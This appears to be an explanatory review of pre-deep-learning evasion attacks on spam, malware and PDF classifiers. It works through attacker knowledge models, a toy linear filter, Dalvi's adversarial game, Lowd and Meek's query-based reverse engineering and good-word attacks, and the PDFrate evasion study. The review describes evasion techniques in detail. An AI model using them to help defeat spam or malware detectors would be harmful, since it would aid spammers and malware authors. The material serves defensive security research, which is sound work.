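# What the attacker knows: describing evasion attacks on spam, malware and PDF classifiers before deep learning

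## Background: classifiers, evasion and what there is to know

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate email. An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained classifier puts it in the wrong category. For example, a spammer might reword an advertisement until the filter lets it through, or a malware author might pad an infected PDF until a detector passes it as harmless. How hard this is depends largely on what the attacker knows. An attacker who can read the filter's settings can calculate the smallest rewording that will get through, while one who has never seen them has to guess. Between 2004 and about 2014, before deep neural networks became the main focus of the field, researchers working on spam and malware developed terms for describing what attackers know. Security researchers still use a version of these terms. *Adversarial Machine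 Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks into white-box, gray-box and black-box according to how much the attacker knows about the system.

Spam, network intrusion and malicious PDFs became the usual test cases because the opponents there were already adapting. *Adversarial Classification*, by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, describes classifiers in such fields losing accuracy soon after deployment as adversaries learn to beat them. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, by Wang, Irani and Pu, describes the same contest in an archive of 5.1 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, by Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto (2018), ranks PDFs as the most dangerous kind of infected document in circulation from 2010 to 2014.

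### How a spam filter works

To build a spam filter, a designer starts with training data, which is old email that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. A learning algorithm needs numbers, so the designer picks a set of measurements, called features, and represents each message by their values. A common choice for text is a bag of words, which uses a fixed vocabulary and records a 1 for each vocabulary word that occurs in the message and a 0 for each one that does not. This representation omits word order and any words outside the vocabulary.

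The learning algorithm then uses the sorted examples to pick a weight for each word, so that spam tends to get a high total and legitimate mail a low one. The weights and a threshold for the total are the filter's parameters. Once training has fixed them, the filter only has to add up the weights for a new message and compare the total with the threshold.

A toy filter with a vocabulary of four words is enough to show all of this.

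| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| free | +2 |
| prize | +1.5 |
| meeting | −1.5 |
| thesis | −1 |

The filter marks a message as spam if its total score exceeds 1.2. "Free prize" scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. "Thesis meeting" scores −2.5, so it goes to the inbox. "Are you free on Tuesday?" scores 2 and is wrongly blocked, a typical mistake for a filter that uses only four words.

In symbols, a message becomes a feature vector x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), with the words in the order of the table, and the score is

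g(x) = 2x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1.5x₃ − x₄.

Researchers call g the discriminant function. "Free prize" is the vector (1, 1, 0, 0). Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in a journal in 2014, work through a spam filter of this form, with vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. They add the threshold to the sum as a constant, called the bias, and compare the result with zero, which leaves the labels unchanged. In the toy example, the bias would be −1.2, and "free prize" would score 2.3 instead of 3.5.

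Real filters use the same arithmetic. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, has a long list of tests, each with a positive or negative score. One test checks whether the sender's address mixes numbers with letters. According to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the program adds up the scores of the tests that match and marks the message as spam if the total reaches the required value. The default is 5.0, which the documentation describes as quite aggressive; it suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider.

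### Evasion and poisoning

A spammer can get "free prize" past the toy filter in two ways. The first, called evasion, is to change the message without changing the filter. Adding the words "meeting" and "thesis" brings the total down to 1.0, so the filter passes the message.

The other is to change the filter by corrupting the data it learns from, which is called a poisoning attack. Suppose the spammer sends the recipients many dull, plausible messages containing "free" and "prize", and the recipients file them as legitimate. If the next round of training lowered both weights to +0.4, "free prize" would total 0.8 and get through unedited. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning from evasion by timing, since poisoning happens during training and evasion happens once the classifier is in use. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*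 that older papers often call poisoning "causative" and evasion "exploratory". A filter that keeps retraining on the mail it receives is vulnerable to both attacks.

The distinction matters for the attacker's knowledge because an evader faces a filter that is already trained. Anything the attacker learns about its weights stays true until someone retrains it.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker may change

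Biggio, Fumera and Roli describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. An experiment on the value of knowledge has to hold goal and capability constant. The three are easy to confuse because a strong attacker tends to have plenty of each.

An attacker who wants a malicious input labelled as legitimate can aim for the smallest change that works or for the lowest score. Zhang and colleagues look for the smallest change. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) object that a defender can undo such an attack by slightly adjusting the threshold, so they have the attacker push the score as low as possible within a fixed limit on changes. For example, "Free prize meeting thesis" scores 1.0, and lowering the toy filter's threshold from 1.2 to 0.9 catches it. A spammer who also misspells "free" and "prize" lowers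 the score to −2.5, which no small adjustment of the threshold will catch, but this takes two more edits and makes the advertisement worse.

Attackers' goals also differ in scope. One spammer needs a particular message to reach a particular person, while another only wants to get as many of a million messages through as possible.

Capability covers what the attacker may change, and by how much. For a bag-of-words filter, the natural unit is the number of vocabulary words the attacker adds or removes, which is the Hamming distance between the old and new vectors. Misspelling a word counts as removing it, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of "cheap" turning into "che@p". A limit on this number represents the requirement that spam keep its sales pitch.

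The toy example shows why capability needs to be treated separately from knowledge. With one edit, even an attacker who knows every number in the filter fails, because the best move, misspelling "free", leaves a score of 1.5, which is still spam. With two edits, any pair of these four is enough: misspelling "free", misspelling "prize", adding "meeting" and adding "thesis". An attacker with a rough idea of which words sound spammy would probably succeed without seeing any of the weights. So we can learn very little from a success rate about how much the attacker's knowledge helped unless we also know how many edits were allowed.

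### What there is to know

An attacker's knowledge is what the attacker has found out about how the filter labels messages. Biggio, Fumera and Roli formally list the parts of this knowledge, and an attacker can have some parts without the others.

Suppose the toy filter's training mail came from a university department, which would explain why "meeting" and "thesis" count in a message's favour. An attacker with a copy of that mail could train a filter on it and test messages against that filter. Even knowing only that the target is a university would help the attacker guess which words look innocent there.

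The feature set is the four words. A spammer who doesn't know them may change "winner" to "w1nner" without changing the score, because "winner" was never in the vocabulary. A spammer who knows the words still doesn't know their weights, though most people could guess the signs of the weights from words this suggestive. Guessing the signs would be much harder for a PDF detector whose features are counts of obscure formatting keywords.

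An attacker may also know what kind of classifier the filter uses. The toy filter is linear, meaning that each word adds the same amount to the score whatever else is in the message. An attacker who knows this can infer that if adding "meeting" lowers one message's score by 1.5, it will do the same for every other message that lacks the word. A nonlinear filter might count "free" only when "prize" is also present, so a trick that worked on one message could fail on the next.

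The parameters are the four weights and the threshold of 1.2. An attacker who has these, and knows the features and the form of the score, can compute how the filter will classify any message without sending it, and doesn't need the training mail to do so. An attacker who has the weights but not the threshold knows which edits help most but not how many are enough.

Last, the attacker may have feedback, meaning the filter's answers to messages the attacker submits. These answers may be only labels. If the toy filter labels "free" as spam but "free meeting", which scores 0.5, as legitimate, the attacker can infer that "meeting" has a negative weight. An attacker who sees scores learns far more, because the toy filter's score for "free" alone is that word's weight. Some real filters disclose their scores. By default, SpamAssassin writes the total score, the required threshold and the names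 of the tests that matched into a header of each message, where anyone with a mailbox behind the filter can read them.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli count feedback as part of the attacker's knowledge, while Vassilev and colleagues list access to queries among the attacker's capabilities. Both choices make sense, because the attacker acts by submitting messages and gains knowledge from the answers. As a result, two papers can describe the same attacker in different terms.

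### Editing a vector and editing a file

So far, we have treated adding or removing words in a message as the same as switching numbers between 0 and 1, which is nearly true in the toy example. To turn (1, 1, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 1, 1), the spammer types "meeting thesis" at the bottom of the email. Biggio, Fumera and Roli relied on this when they simulated their spam attack by altering the vectors without producing any emails.

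*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes evasion in general terms. Real objects such as emails, programs and PDFs belong to the problem space. A feature mapping φ turns each object z into a vector x = φ(z) in the feature space, and the classifier uses only x. An attack algorithm that computes the best vector must therefore still find an object that maps to it, which the paper calls the inverse feature-mapping problem. There may be many such objects or none. In the toy example, an empty email and "fr3e pr1ze" both map to (0, 0, 0, 0), but only the second works as spam.

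The new object also has to be usable. Pierazzi and colleagues ask which edits the attacker can make, whether the object still works, whether it looks plausible to a person, and whether the edits survive preprocessing. A spammer who hides "meeting thesis" in white text on a white background keeps the email plausible to its reader, but the hidden words don't help if the mail server removes invisible text before classification.

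The PDF format makes some changes harder for an attacker than others. A PDF consists of a header, a body of numbered objects (text, images, scripts), a cross-reference table that gives the position of each object, and a trailer that marks where the reading program should start. Keywords such as /JavaScript mark what an object does, and some detectors work by counting them. Biggio, Corona and colleagues note that adding objects is easy, because anyone can append an updated version to an existing file, while removing them tends to corrupt the file. They therefore let their simulated attacker raise keyword counts but not lower them. In the toy example, the same rule would permit adding "meeting" but forbid misspelling "free".

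Even additions can go wrong, because features depend on one another. Šrndić and Laskov, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked PDFrate, an online service that scores PDFs for malicious content. Their method inserts text in a gap between the cross-reference table and the trailer. PDF readers skip over the gap, but PDFrate searches the raw bytes of the file and counts whatever it finds there. For one malicious file they printed the values before the attack, the values that the attack algorithm computed, and the values of the file they could actually build. Some of them:

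| Feature | Original file | Computed target | Actual new file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Count of "obj" | 14 | 922 | 922 |
| Count of "endobj" | 11 | 918 | 465 |
| JavaScript count | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| File size | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |

The target file size is impossible. The target length for the author's name contradicts other values in the same vector, which specified two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters. These add up to eleven, so the file got an eleven-character name. The JavaScript count stayed at 3 because the attackers could add content but could not safely take the exploit apart. Šrndić and Laskov accepted the mismatch and judged the files close enough to the target to be useful for evasion. They also ran the files through a separate malware analyser to check that the exploits still worked.

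PDFrate's designers had tested its resistance to evasion by replacing the six most important features directly in the feature vectors with random values typical of harmless files. Šrndić and Laskov regard this as unrealistic because the features are too interdependent for an attacker to count on building a real PDF with those values. Even an attacker who knows a detector's features and weights perfectly may be unable to build a file with the feature values needed to evade it.

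## Perfect knowledge: the attacker who can read the spam filter

An attacker has perfect knowledge (PK) of a classifier when they know everything about it that the attack needs. Many papers call this the white-box case. It is the easiest case to analyse because the best attack can be calculated. Dalvi and colleagues started with this case in 2004, when they mathematically modelled a spammer who knows the filter completely and a defender who knows the spammer just as well.

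### The spammer's move

The model is a game between the spammer and the defender, who runs the filter. In the experiments, the defender gains 1 for every message the filter labels correctly, loses 1 for every spam it lets through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment, for every legitimate message it blocks. The spammer gains 20 for each spam that gets through, minus a penalty for the changes made to it. The spammer can't alter legitimate mail or the training data, so this is evasion without poisoning.

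The defender starts with a naive Bayes filter, the standard choice for spam at the time, and trains it by counting how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. If a word occurs in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages, finding it in a new message multiplies the odds of spam by eight. The method is called naive because it treats words as independent, so it can multiply all these ratios together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the filter is linear, like the toy one.

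The payoffs then determine how high the odds of spam must be for blocking to be worthwhile. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the odds must exceed (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1, and with a penalty of 1,000, they must exceed 500.5 to 1.

A spammer whose message is over the threshold wants to get it under as cheaply as possible. Write LO(xᵢ) for what feature i adds to the log odds, Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) for the cost of changing that feature from xᵢ to xᵢ′, and gap(x) for the amount by which the message exceeds the threshold. The spammer's problem is to

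minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) subject to Σ [LO(xᵢ) − LO(xᵢ′)] ≥ gap(x).

Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage. The spammer sends the disguised message if the camouflage costs less than the 20 the spammer stands to gain, and otherwise sends the original.

To solve this problem, the spammer needs to know which words the filter measures, what each one contributes and where the threshold lies. The paper grants all of this by assuming that both players know each other's costs and payoffs, as well as the trained naive Bayes model, including its features and estimated probabilities. It also assumes that the spammer thinks the defender isn't expecting an attack.

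### The defender's reply

The defender moves next, knowing exactly how the spammer will disguise each message. When a message x′ arrives, the defender asks which spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities. This total replaces the old estimate of how likely spam is to look like x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′.

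The sum also includes x′ if the spammer would send it unchanged. Nobody disguises legitimate mail, so its probabilities don't change.

Suppose a spammer facing the toy filter can only add words, and adding two is still worthwhile. The smallest change that gets "free prize" past the filter is to send "free prize meeting thesis", which scores 1.0, below the threshold of 1.2. The defender knows this, so when "free prize meeting thesis" arrives, the defender counts the probability of "free prize" towards the probability that the message is spam.

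The same formula makes the adapted filter let through a plain "free prize" message. A spammer who follows the optimal plan would never send it undisguised, so the defender's estimate of the probability that spam looks like this drops to zero. A spammer who changed nothing would therefore get past a filter built to stop an optimal one. Dalvi and colleagues noticed that the same effect makes the adapted filter block fewer legitimate messages, because a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably innocent.

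Dalvi and colleagues stopped after one move by each player instead of looking for a Nash equilibrium, the usual solution in game theory, which is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. They rejected it partly because finding one would generally take far too much computation, and partly because it assumes an opponent who plays optimally, which they considered highly unrealistic here.

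### Results on two collections of email

Dalvi and colleagues tested the model on two collections. Ling-Spam contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. The other, Email-Data, contains 642 legitimate messages and 789 spam. The spammer could disguise a message in one of three ways: by adding up to 20 words, by adding words with up to 200 characters in total, or by replacing up to 20 words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. With a penalty of 10, the filters missed the following numbers of the 481 spam messages in Ling-Spam:

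| Spammer's method | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the adapted filter |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Swapping in synonyms | 408 | 164 |

A spammer who knew the filter and could add 20 words got every message through. Raising the penalty to 1,000 made the ordinary filter flag less mail, and it missed 165 spam messages even without an attack. Adding words still got every spam message past it, while the adapted filter missed 164. On Email-Data, where more than half the messages are spam, the attack pushed the ordinary filter's average payoff below zero.

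The spammer knows the same things in all three attacks, so the differences between them come from what the spammer may change. Synonyms give the spammer far fewer options than the whole vocabulary does, and 73 messages failed to get through even though the spammer knew the filter's probabilities.

The adapted filter's results call for more caution because it was tested only on messages that the spammer had disguised to beat the old naive Bayes model. The spammer had perfect knowledge of that model, which was no longer in use, and would have chosen other disguises if they had known about its replacement.

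Dalvi and colleagues studied a repeated game between spammer and filter. After each round, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the current filter's labels and used it to plan the next attack. The adapted filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game never stabilized. In the version where the spammer added words, the defender's payoff alternated between two values. Words that looked innocent in one round appeared in so much spam that they began to look suspicious, so the spammer dropped them. Once they looked innocent again, the spammer went back to using them.

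### The best attack on a linear filter

The spammer's problem becomes very easy if every edit costs the same. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, by Biggio and colleagues, gives the attacker a maximum number of word changes, n_max, and asks for the lowest score within that limit:

minimise Σ wᵢxᵢ′ subject to Σ |xᵢ′ − xᵢ| ≤ n_max.

Because the filter is linear, one ranking of the words works for every message. The attacker sorts the vocabulary by the absolute value of the weights and works down the list until reaching the limit. Along the way, the attacker misspells any word in the message that has a positive weight and adds any missing word that has a negative weight.

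For the toy filter, the order is "free" (2), then "prize" and "meeting" (1.5 each), then "thesis" (1). Misspelling "free" lowers the score of "free prize" from 3.5 to 1.5, which is still too high to pass. Adding "meeting" then lowers the score to 0, and the message passes. Removing "prize" instead of adding "meeting" would have had the same effect, since the two weights are equal in size.

Biggio and colleagues say this attacker has perfect knowledge even without the training mail or any feedback, since neither would add anything. Perfect knowledge therefore means knowing enough to compute the best attack, which may not require knowing everything.

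The problem is harder when some changes count more than others. Suppose that a spammer wants to get the one-word message "free", with its score of 2, past the toy filter by adding as few letters as possible. "Meeting" lowers the score by more than "thesis" does, both in total and per letter, but "thesis" is one letter shorter and is enough to bring the score down to 1.0. Finding the best combination of changes is in general a version of the knapsack problem, for which no fast exact method is known. Dalvi and colleagues got around this by rounding the log odds to whole units and building up the answer one feature at a time. Their program took about half a second per email when changes were counted by length and under 5 milliseconds in the other two cases, so computing power was not much of an obstacle for a spammer who had the weights.

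### Eight filters that looked the same

Biggio and colleagues used this attack to choose between filters. They took the first 20,000 messages, in order of arrival, from TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. They trained the filters on the first 10,000 and tested them on the next 10,000. They compared two learning algorithms that produce linear filters. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, while logistic regression fits weights that predict the probability of spam. They trained each algorithm with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words, producing eight filters.

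They scored each filter by the area under the curve of the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail blocked, counting only the part of the curve where the filter blocks at most 10% of legitimate mail. A perfect filter scores 0.1, and one that catches no spam in that range scores 0.

Without an attack, the eight filters performed very similarly, and a designer looking only at ordinary accuracy could have picked any of them. Under attack, their scores fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did clearly better than the other seven at every number of changes. Every filter's score still reached zero after between 30 and 50 word changes, meaning that the attacker had got all the spam in the test through.

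A likely reason for the differences is how the filters spread their weights. If the toy filter gave "free" a weight of 3 and "prize" a weight of 0.5, "free prize" would still score 3.5, but misspelling "free" would now be enough to get it through. Globerson and Roweis argue that a classifier is more robust if no single feature carries too much weight.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, measured how evenly filters spread weight across words, using 20,000 training and 20,000 test messages from the same email collection. Their scale runs from 0, when one word has all the weight, to 1, when all words have equal weight. With 20,000 words, logistic regression scored 0.309 and the support vector machine 0.233, which fits the later finding that logistic regression was harder to evade. Bagging, which trains several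 filters on random resamples of the mail and combines them, raised these scores to as much as 0.346 and 0.274. It also made both kinds of filter harder to evade without hurting their performance on unmodified mail.

Designers can also influence the weights more directly. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) reports that the right regularizer, a penalty on the weights during training, can drastically improve a linear classifier's security. The right regularizer depends on the kind of attack. According to the 2010 paper, SpamAssassin's developers manually adjusted the weights their learning algorithm produced because they did not trust the originals to be robust enough.

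### Do real spammers know this much?

Attackers usually don't have perfect knowledge of the spam filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call perfect knowledge of the classifier an "unrealistic assumption" and replace it with an attacker who learns by sending queries. Dalvi and colleagues thought it unlikely that the attacker and defender would know all of each other's parameters, but plausible that each could make a rough guess. They left incomplete information to future work.

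Their model assumes that the spammer knows the filter and that the defender knows the spammer's costs and payoffs. These assumptions face different objections. The adapted filter is so effective because of the second one, which Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues drop in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*. Their defender treats the spammer's payoffs and beliefs as uncertain, simulates many possible spammers and weighs each disguise by how often it comes up. This approach did about as well as the game-theoretic solution when the real spammer behaved much as the defender expected, and better when the spammer's beliefs differed from what the defender had assumed.

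In the same paper's tests on Ling-Spam, adding at most two words per message got every spam message past an ordinary naive Bayes filter, while the filter that allowed for an uncertain attacker missed about 6%.

The 2010 paper by Biggio and colleagues repeated the word-change attack with the ranking of words partly or completely scrambled, which indicates how much a spammer loses by not having the weights. Lowering the logistic regression filter's score from 0.099 to 0.08 took fewer than 20 changes per message with the correct ranking and more than 60 with a scrambled one. The gap would probably be wider for a real outsider, because even the attacker with the random ranking knew the vocabulary and, as the paper describes the procedure, changed words only in the direction that helped.

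Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008), in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, hid the weights on purpose. They prepared 100 sets of weights for SpamAssassin's 619 tests, from which the defender could pick any one. With no attack, the filter missed 0.97% of spam on average. It missed 19.55% against an attacker who knew which set was in use, and 11.21% against one who knew all 100 sets but not which one the defender had picked. Hiding the choice therefore cut the increase in missed spam by a little under half. Both attackers could lower the score of any test if they accepted a penalty, which gave them more freedom than a spammer editing real messages would have.

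Assuming full knowledge overstates what a typical spammer can do, but the usual defense is that it gives a worst case. For a linear filter and a fixed number of word changes, no attacker can lower a message's score more than one who knows the weights. If a filter still catches 60% of spam after that attacker makes ten changes to each message, it will catch at least 60% when anyone else makes ten. A designer can also run the test before deploying the filter, without predicting what spammers will guess about it.

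Testing against a worst case also suits what Biggio and colleagues call security by design, which means building systems that don't depend on keeping their details secret, much as Kerckhoffs's principle requires of ciphers. Some details are public anyway, since the SpamAssassin project publishes its tests with their default weights. A spammer facing an installation that nobody has customised already knows most of the filter.

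A worst-case test is less reliable for deciding which of two filters will do better against ordinary spammers. Suppose one filter relies heavily on the word "free" and another relies just as heavily on an obscure quirk of the message header. An attacker who can read the weights can evade either filter with one change, so the test rates them equally. Most spammers would guess "free" and few would guess the quirk, so the second filter would probably catch more spam, at least until somebody found out how it worked.

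## Knowledge gained by querying the classifier

A spammer who can't read a filter's weights can still open an account behind the filter, send it messages and see which ones arrive. In 2005, Lowd and Meek developed a theory of such attacks in response to work by Dalvi and colleagues, which assumed that the spammer had complete knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek argued that in practice attackers learn about a classifier through some mix of prior knowledge, observation and experiment. They focused on experiment and asked how many test messages an attacker needs to find a good disguise.

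### Lowd and Meek's version of the problem

They called the problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. The attacker starts with one message that the filter labels as spam and one that it labels as legitimate. The attacker can then make membership queries, each of which submits one input and gets back its label but no score. The attacker also has a cost function, which measures how far a message has moved from the ideal sales pitch, xᵃ:

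a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|.

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. For a spammer, removing the product's name would have a higher cost than removing most other words. If every aᵢ is 1, the total cost is the number of words changed.

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that gets past the classifier. The attacker wants an input with that cost, or at least one whose cost is no more than k times as high. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers ACRE k-learnable if some method always finds such an input with a polynomial number of queries, which roughly means that the number of queries grows like a fixed power of the number of features. The toy filter's four words allow only 16 vectors, but trying every possible message doesn't qualify because each extra word doubles that number.

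The attacker only needs to find one message that passes the filter and is close to the one they want to send, not learn how the filter treats every message. But Lowd and Meek assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of feature values. They describe this as an idealization and set aside the problem of discovering the features, which differs between applications.

The attacker also needs some idea of what kind of classifier is in use, because no method works on every kind. Suppose a filter passes exactly two messages, and the attacker starts with the one that is useless for selling anything. Each rejection rules out only the message tried, so finding the other one takes a lucky guess or an exhaustive search. Lowd and Meek's main results are therefore about linear filters, where the attacker also learns something about other messages from each answer.

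### Measuring the weights

The easier case is a linear filter whose features can take any numerical value. Suppose the toy filter works this way, so that a message can contain 0.8 of the word "prize". The attacker has the spam message "free prize", or (1, 1, 0, 0), and the legitimate message "thesis meeting", or (0, 0, 1, 1).

The attacker first edits the spam message towards the legitimate one, a single feature at a time, until the label changes. Removing "free" leaves "prize", which scores 1.5 and is still spam. Removing "prize" as well leaves an empty message, which passes. The attacker now has two messages that differ only in "prize" and get different labels, which proves that "prize" counts towards spam. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness, because it proves whether the word's weight is positive or negative.

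Next, the attacker uses binary search to find how much "prize" a message can contain before the filter blocks it. The limit is 0.8, because 0.8 × 1.5 equals the threshold of 1.2. The attacker then lowers "prize" by one unit, to −0.2, which puts the message exactly one unit of "prize" below the threshold. The theory lets the attacker submit any vector, even though no real email contains a negative amount of a word.

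The attacker can now measure the other words' weights relative to that of "prize". Starting from the same message each time, the attacker searches for the change in each word that brings the score back up to the threshold. For "free" this is an increase of 0.75, so its weight must be 1/0.75, or 1.33, times that of "prize". For "meeting" it is a decrease of 1, and for "thesis" a decrease of 1.5, so their weights are −1 and −0.67 times that of "prize". These ratios are correct, so the attacker has recovered the toy filter's weights, up to a common scale, using only its labels.

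The lowest-cost disguise then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, because changing any other feature would cost more for the same reduction in score. If all features cost the same to change, the best one is "free", and lowering it by 1.15 brings the score of "free prize" down to the threshold.

Binary search only gives approximate answers, so Lowd and Meek's theorem guarantees a disguise whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any positive ε the attacker chooses. Each step of the search halves the error, so a measurement ten times as precise takes only three or four more queries.

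### Words that are either present or absent

In a real bag-of-words filter, a message either contains "free" or it doesn't, and the attacker can't add a fraction of the word. This makes the filter's weights much harder to measure. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a word has a sign witness, a pair of messages that differ only in that word and are classified differently, is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

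Suppose a filter gives three words weights of 3, 5 and 9, gives a fourth a weight of 0.5, and blocks any message that totals more than 13. The fourth word can change a label only if the other words total exactly 13. No combination of 3, 5 and 9 does, so the word never affects the label. If the threshold were 12, a message containing the words weighing 3 and 9 would pass, and adding the fourth word would get it blocked. With many words, finding a witness means finding a set of weights that adds up to a given total. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is hard even when all the numbers are known, so an attacker who could read every weight would face the same difficulty.

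However, a spammer doesn't need to know the sign of every weight, because a word without a sign witness never changes a label. Lowd and Meek's method for this case starts with the legitimate message, treats it as a heavily edited version of the spam, and reduces the number of edits without measuring any weights. The attacker tries undoing each edit in turn, then replacing each pair of edits with a single new one, and keeps any change that still lets the message through.

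For the toy filter, the spammer wants to send "free prize" and starts from "meeting thesis". Turning one into the other takes four changes, removing two words and adding two.

| Query | Message sent | Score (hidden from the spammer) | Label | Changes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore "free" | free meeting thesis | −0.5 | Legitimate | 3 |
| Restore "prize" | free prize meeting thesis | 1.0 | Legitimate | 2 |
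| Drop "meeting" | free prize thesis | 2.5 | Spam | 2 |
| Drop "thesis" | free prize meeting | 2.0 | Spam | 2 |
| Drop both, misspell "free" | prize | 1.5 | Spam | 2 |
| Drop both, misspell "prize" | free | 2.0 | Spam | 2 |

After six queries, the spammer has nothing left to try and sends "free prize meeting thesis", which has two changes, the minimum for this filter. The spammer still doesn't know any of the weights, or even whether "free" counts for more than "prize".

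This search can stop before it reaches the minimum number of changes, but never at more than twice that number. Suppose the current disguise has ten changes and another disguise would work with only four. The four must also lower the score enough to evade the classifier, so the best of them must lower it by more than the two weakest of the ten combined. Replacing those two with that one would therefore have worked, and the search would have found the replacement. The full proof also covers changes that the two disguises share. The guarantee applies only when the attacker counts every change equally.

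### Results on Hotmail spam filters

Lowd and Meek tested the Boolean search on two spam filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which here is the same as logistic regression. Both filters had almost 290,000 features and were trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Lowd and Meek set both to block 10% of legitimate mail, a figure they considered inflated by users' inconsistent labelling.

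They also relaxed the assumption that the attacker knows every feature. Apart from the search for a first sign witness, the simulated spammer could change only words from a list: 23,000 English dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words. All of them were features of the filter. Each row of the table covers 1,000 attempts to disguise a message, leaving out the attempts that failed to find a witness:

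| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

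In more than half the successful attempts, the disguise needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum. The worst disguise needed 50% more, within the theoretical limit of 100%. Lowd and Meek needed the filter's weights to find the minimum, so these figures measure how much the spammer lost by not knowing the weights. For spammers who could send enough queries, this loss was about one word in eight.

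The number of queries is a bigger obstacle. The longest search against naive Bayes took almost 6.5 million queries. Shorter word lists cut the median number by about 90%, but required changing a few more words. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse and expected that a spammer with some knowledge of the field could succeed with far fewer queries.

The method also failed in 16.3% of attempts against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. In these attempts, the spammer never found a sign witness because swapping words in the body of the email wasn't enough to change the label. Other features, such as those from the headers, presumably had too much influence. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually fix this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

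### Guessing good words and testing them

Disguising one message at a time is slow, so spammers would get more use out of a list of words that look innocent to the filter, which they could add to anything they send. People already disagreed about whether spammers could find such a list. According to *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), the filtering pioneer Paul Graham argued in 2002 that they could not. The most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of friends and family and the vocabulary of their job. These differ from one recipient to the next, and Graham thought spammers had no way to learn them.

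At a 2004 spam conference at MIT, John Graham-Cumming of the POPFile filter project presented a test of whether feedback helps a spammer evade a filter. When he added random words to a short spam message without any feedback, only 0.04% of the modified messages got through. He then added a web bug, a remote image that reveals when a message has been received, and used the results to train a second Bayesian filter on the added words. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message through. He called this an active poisoning attack, but it would now be called evasion.

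He considered the attack impractical, and blocking remote images stops it. An easier option is to look for the recipient's vocabulary online. In *spam classification breaker*, a mailing list post from February 2004, Graham-Cumming reported trying this on himself. About 40% of the uncommon words he found near his email address on the web were "pure ham", or strongly associated with legitimate mail. This worked less well than the feedback method but needed no test messages. The result undermines Graham's argument that spammers can't discover personal vocabulary.

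A year later, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek compared spammers with and without feedback on the Hotmail filters. They measured an attack by the number of added words needed to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

Without feedback from the filter, the spammer has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because many spammers were already adding them. Words common in ordinary English lowered the spam score, but so slowly that a spammer would need between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best guesses were words much more common in ordinary text than in spam, which a spammer can find by comparing public collections of each. With the right collection of ordinary text, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

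Without feedback, though, a spammer doesn't know which collection will work best. Reuters news articles gave the 112-word list for naive Bayes, but a list from the same source would have needed 735 words against maximum entropy. Messages from Usenet, an early online discussion system, gave the best list for maximum entropy and the worst for naive Bayes, at 257 words.

With feedback, the spammer can test each word. The spammer learns very little from Graham-Cumming's method of adding random groups of words if the filter blocks nearly everything. At the 0.04% delivery rate from his earlier test, about four of 10,000 messages would arrive. Lowd and Meek solved this by first finding a sign witness, which provides a message that is only barely spam. The spammer adds one dictionary word at a time to this message, and any word that gets it through is a good word.

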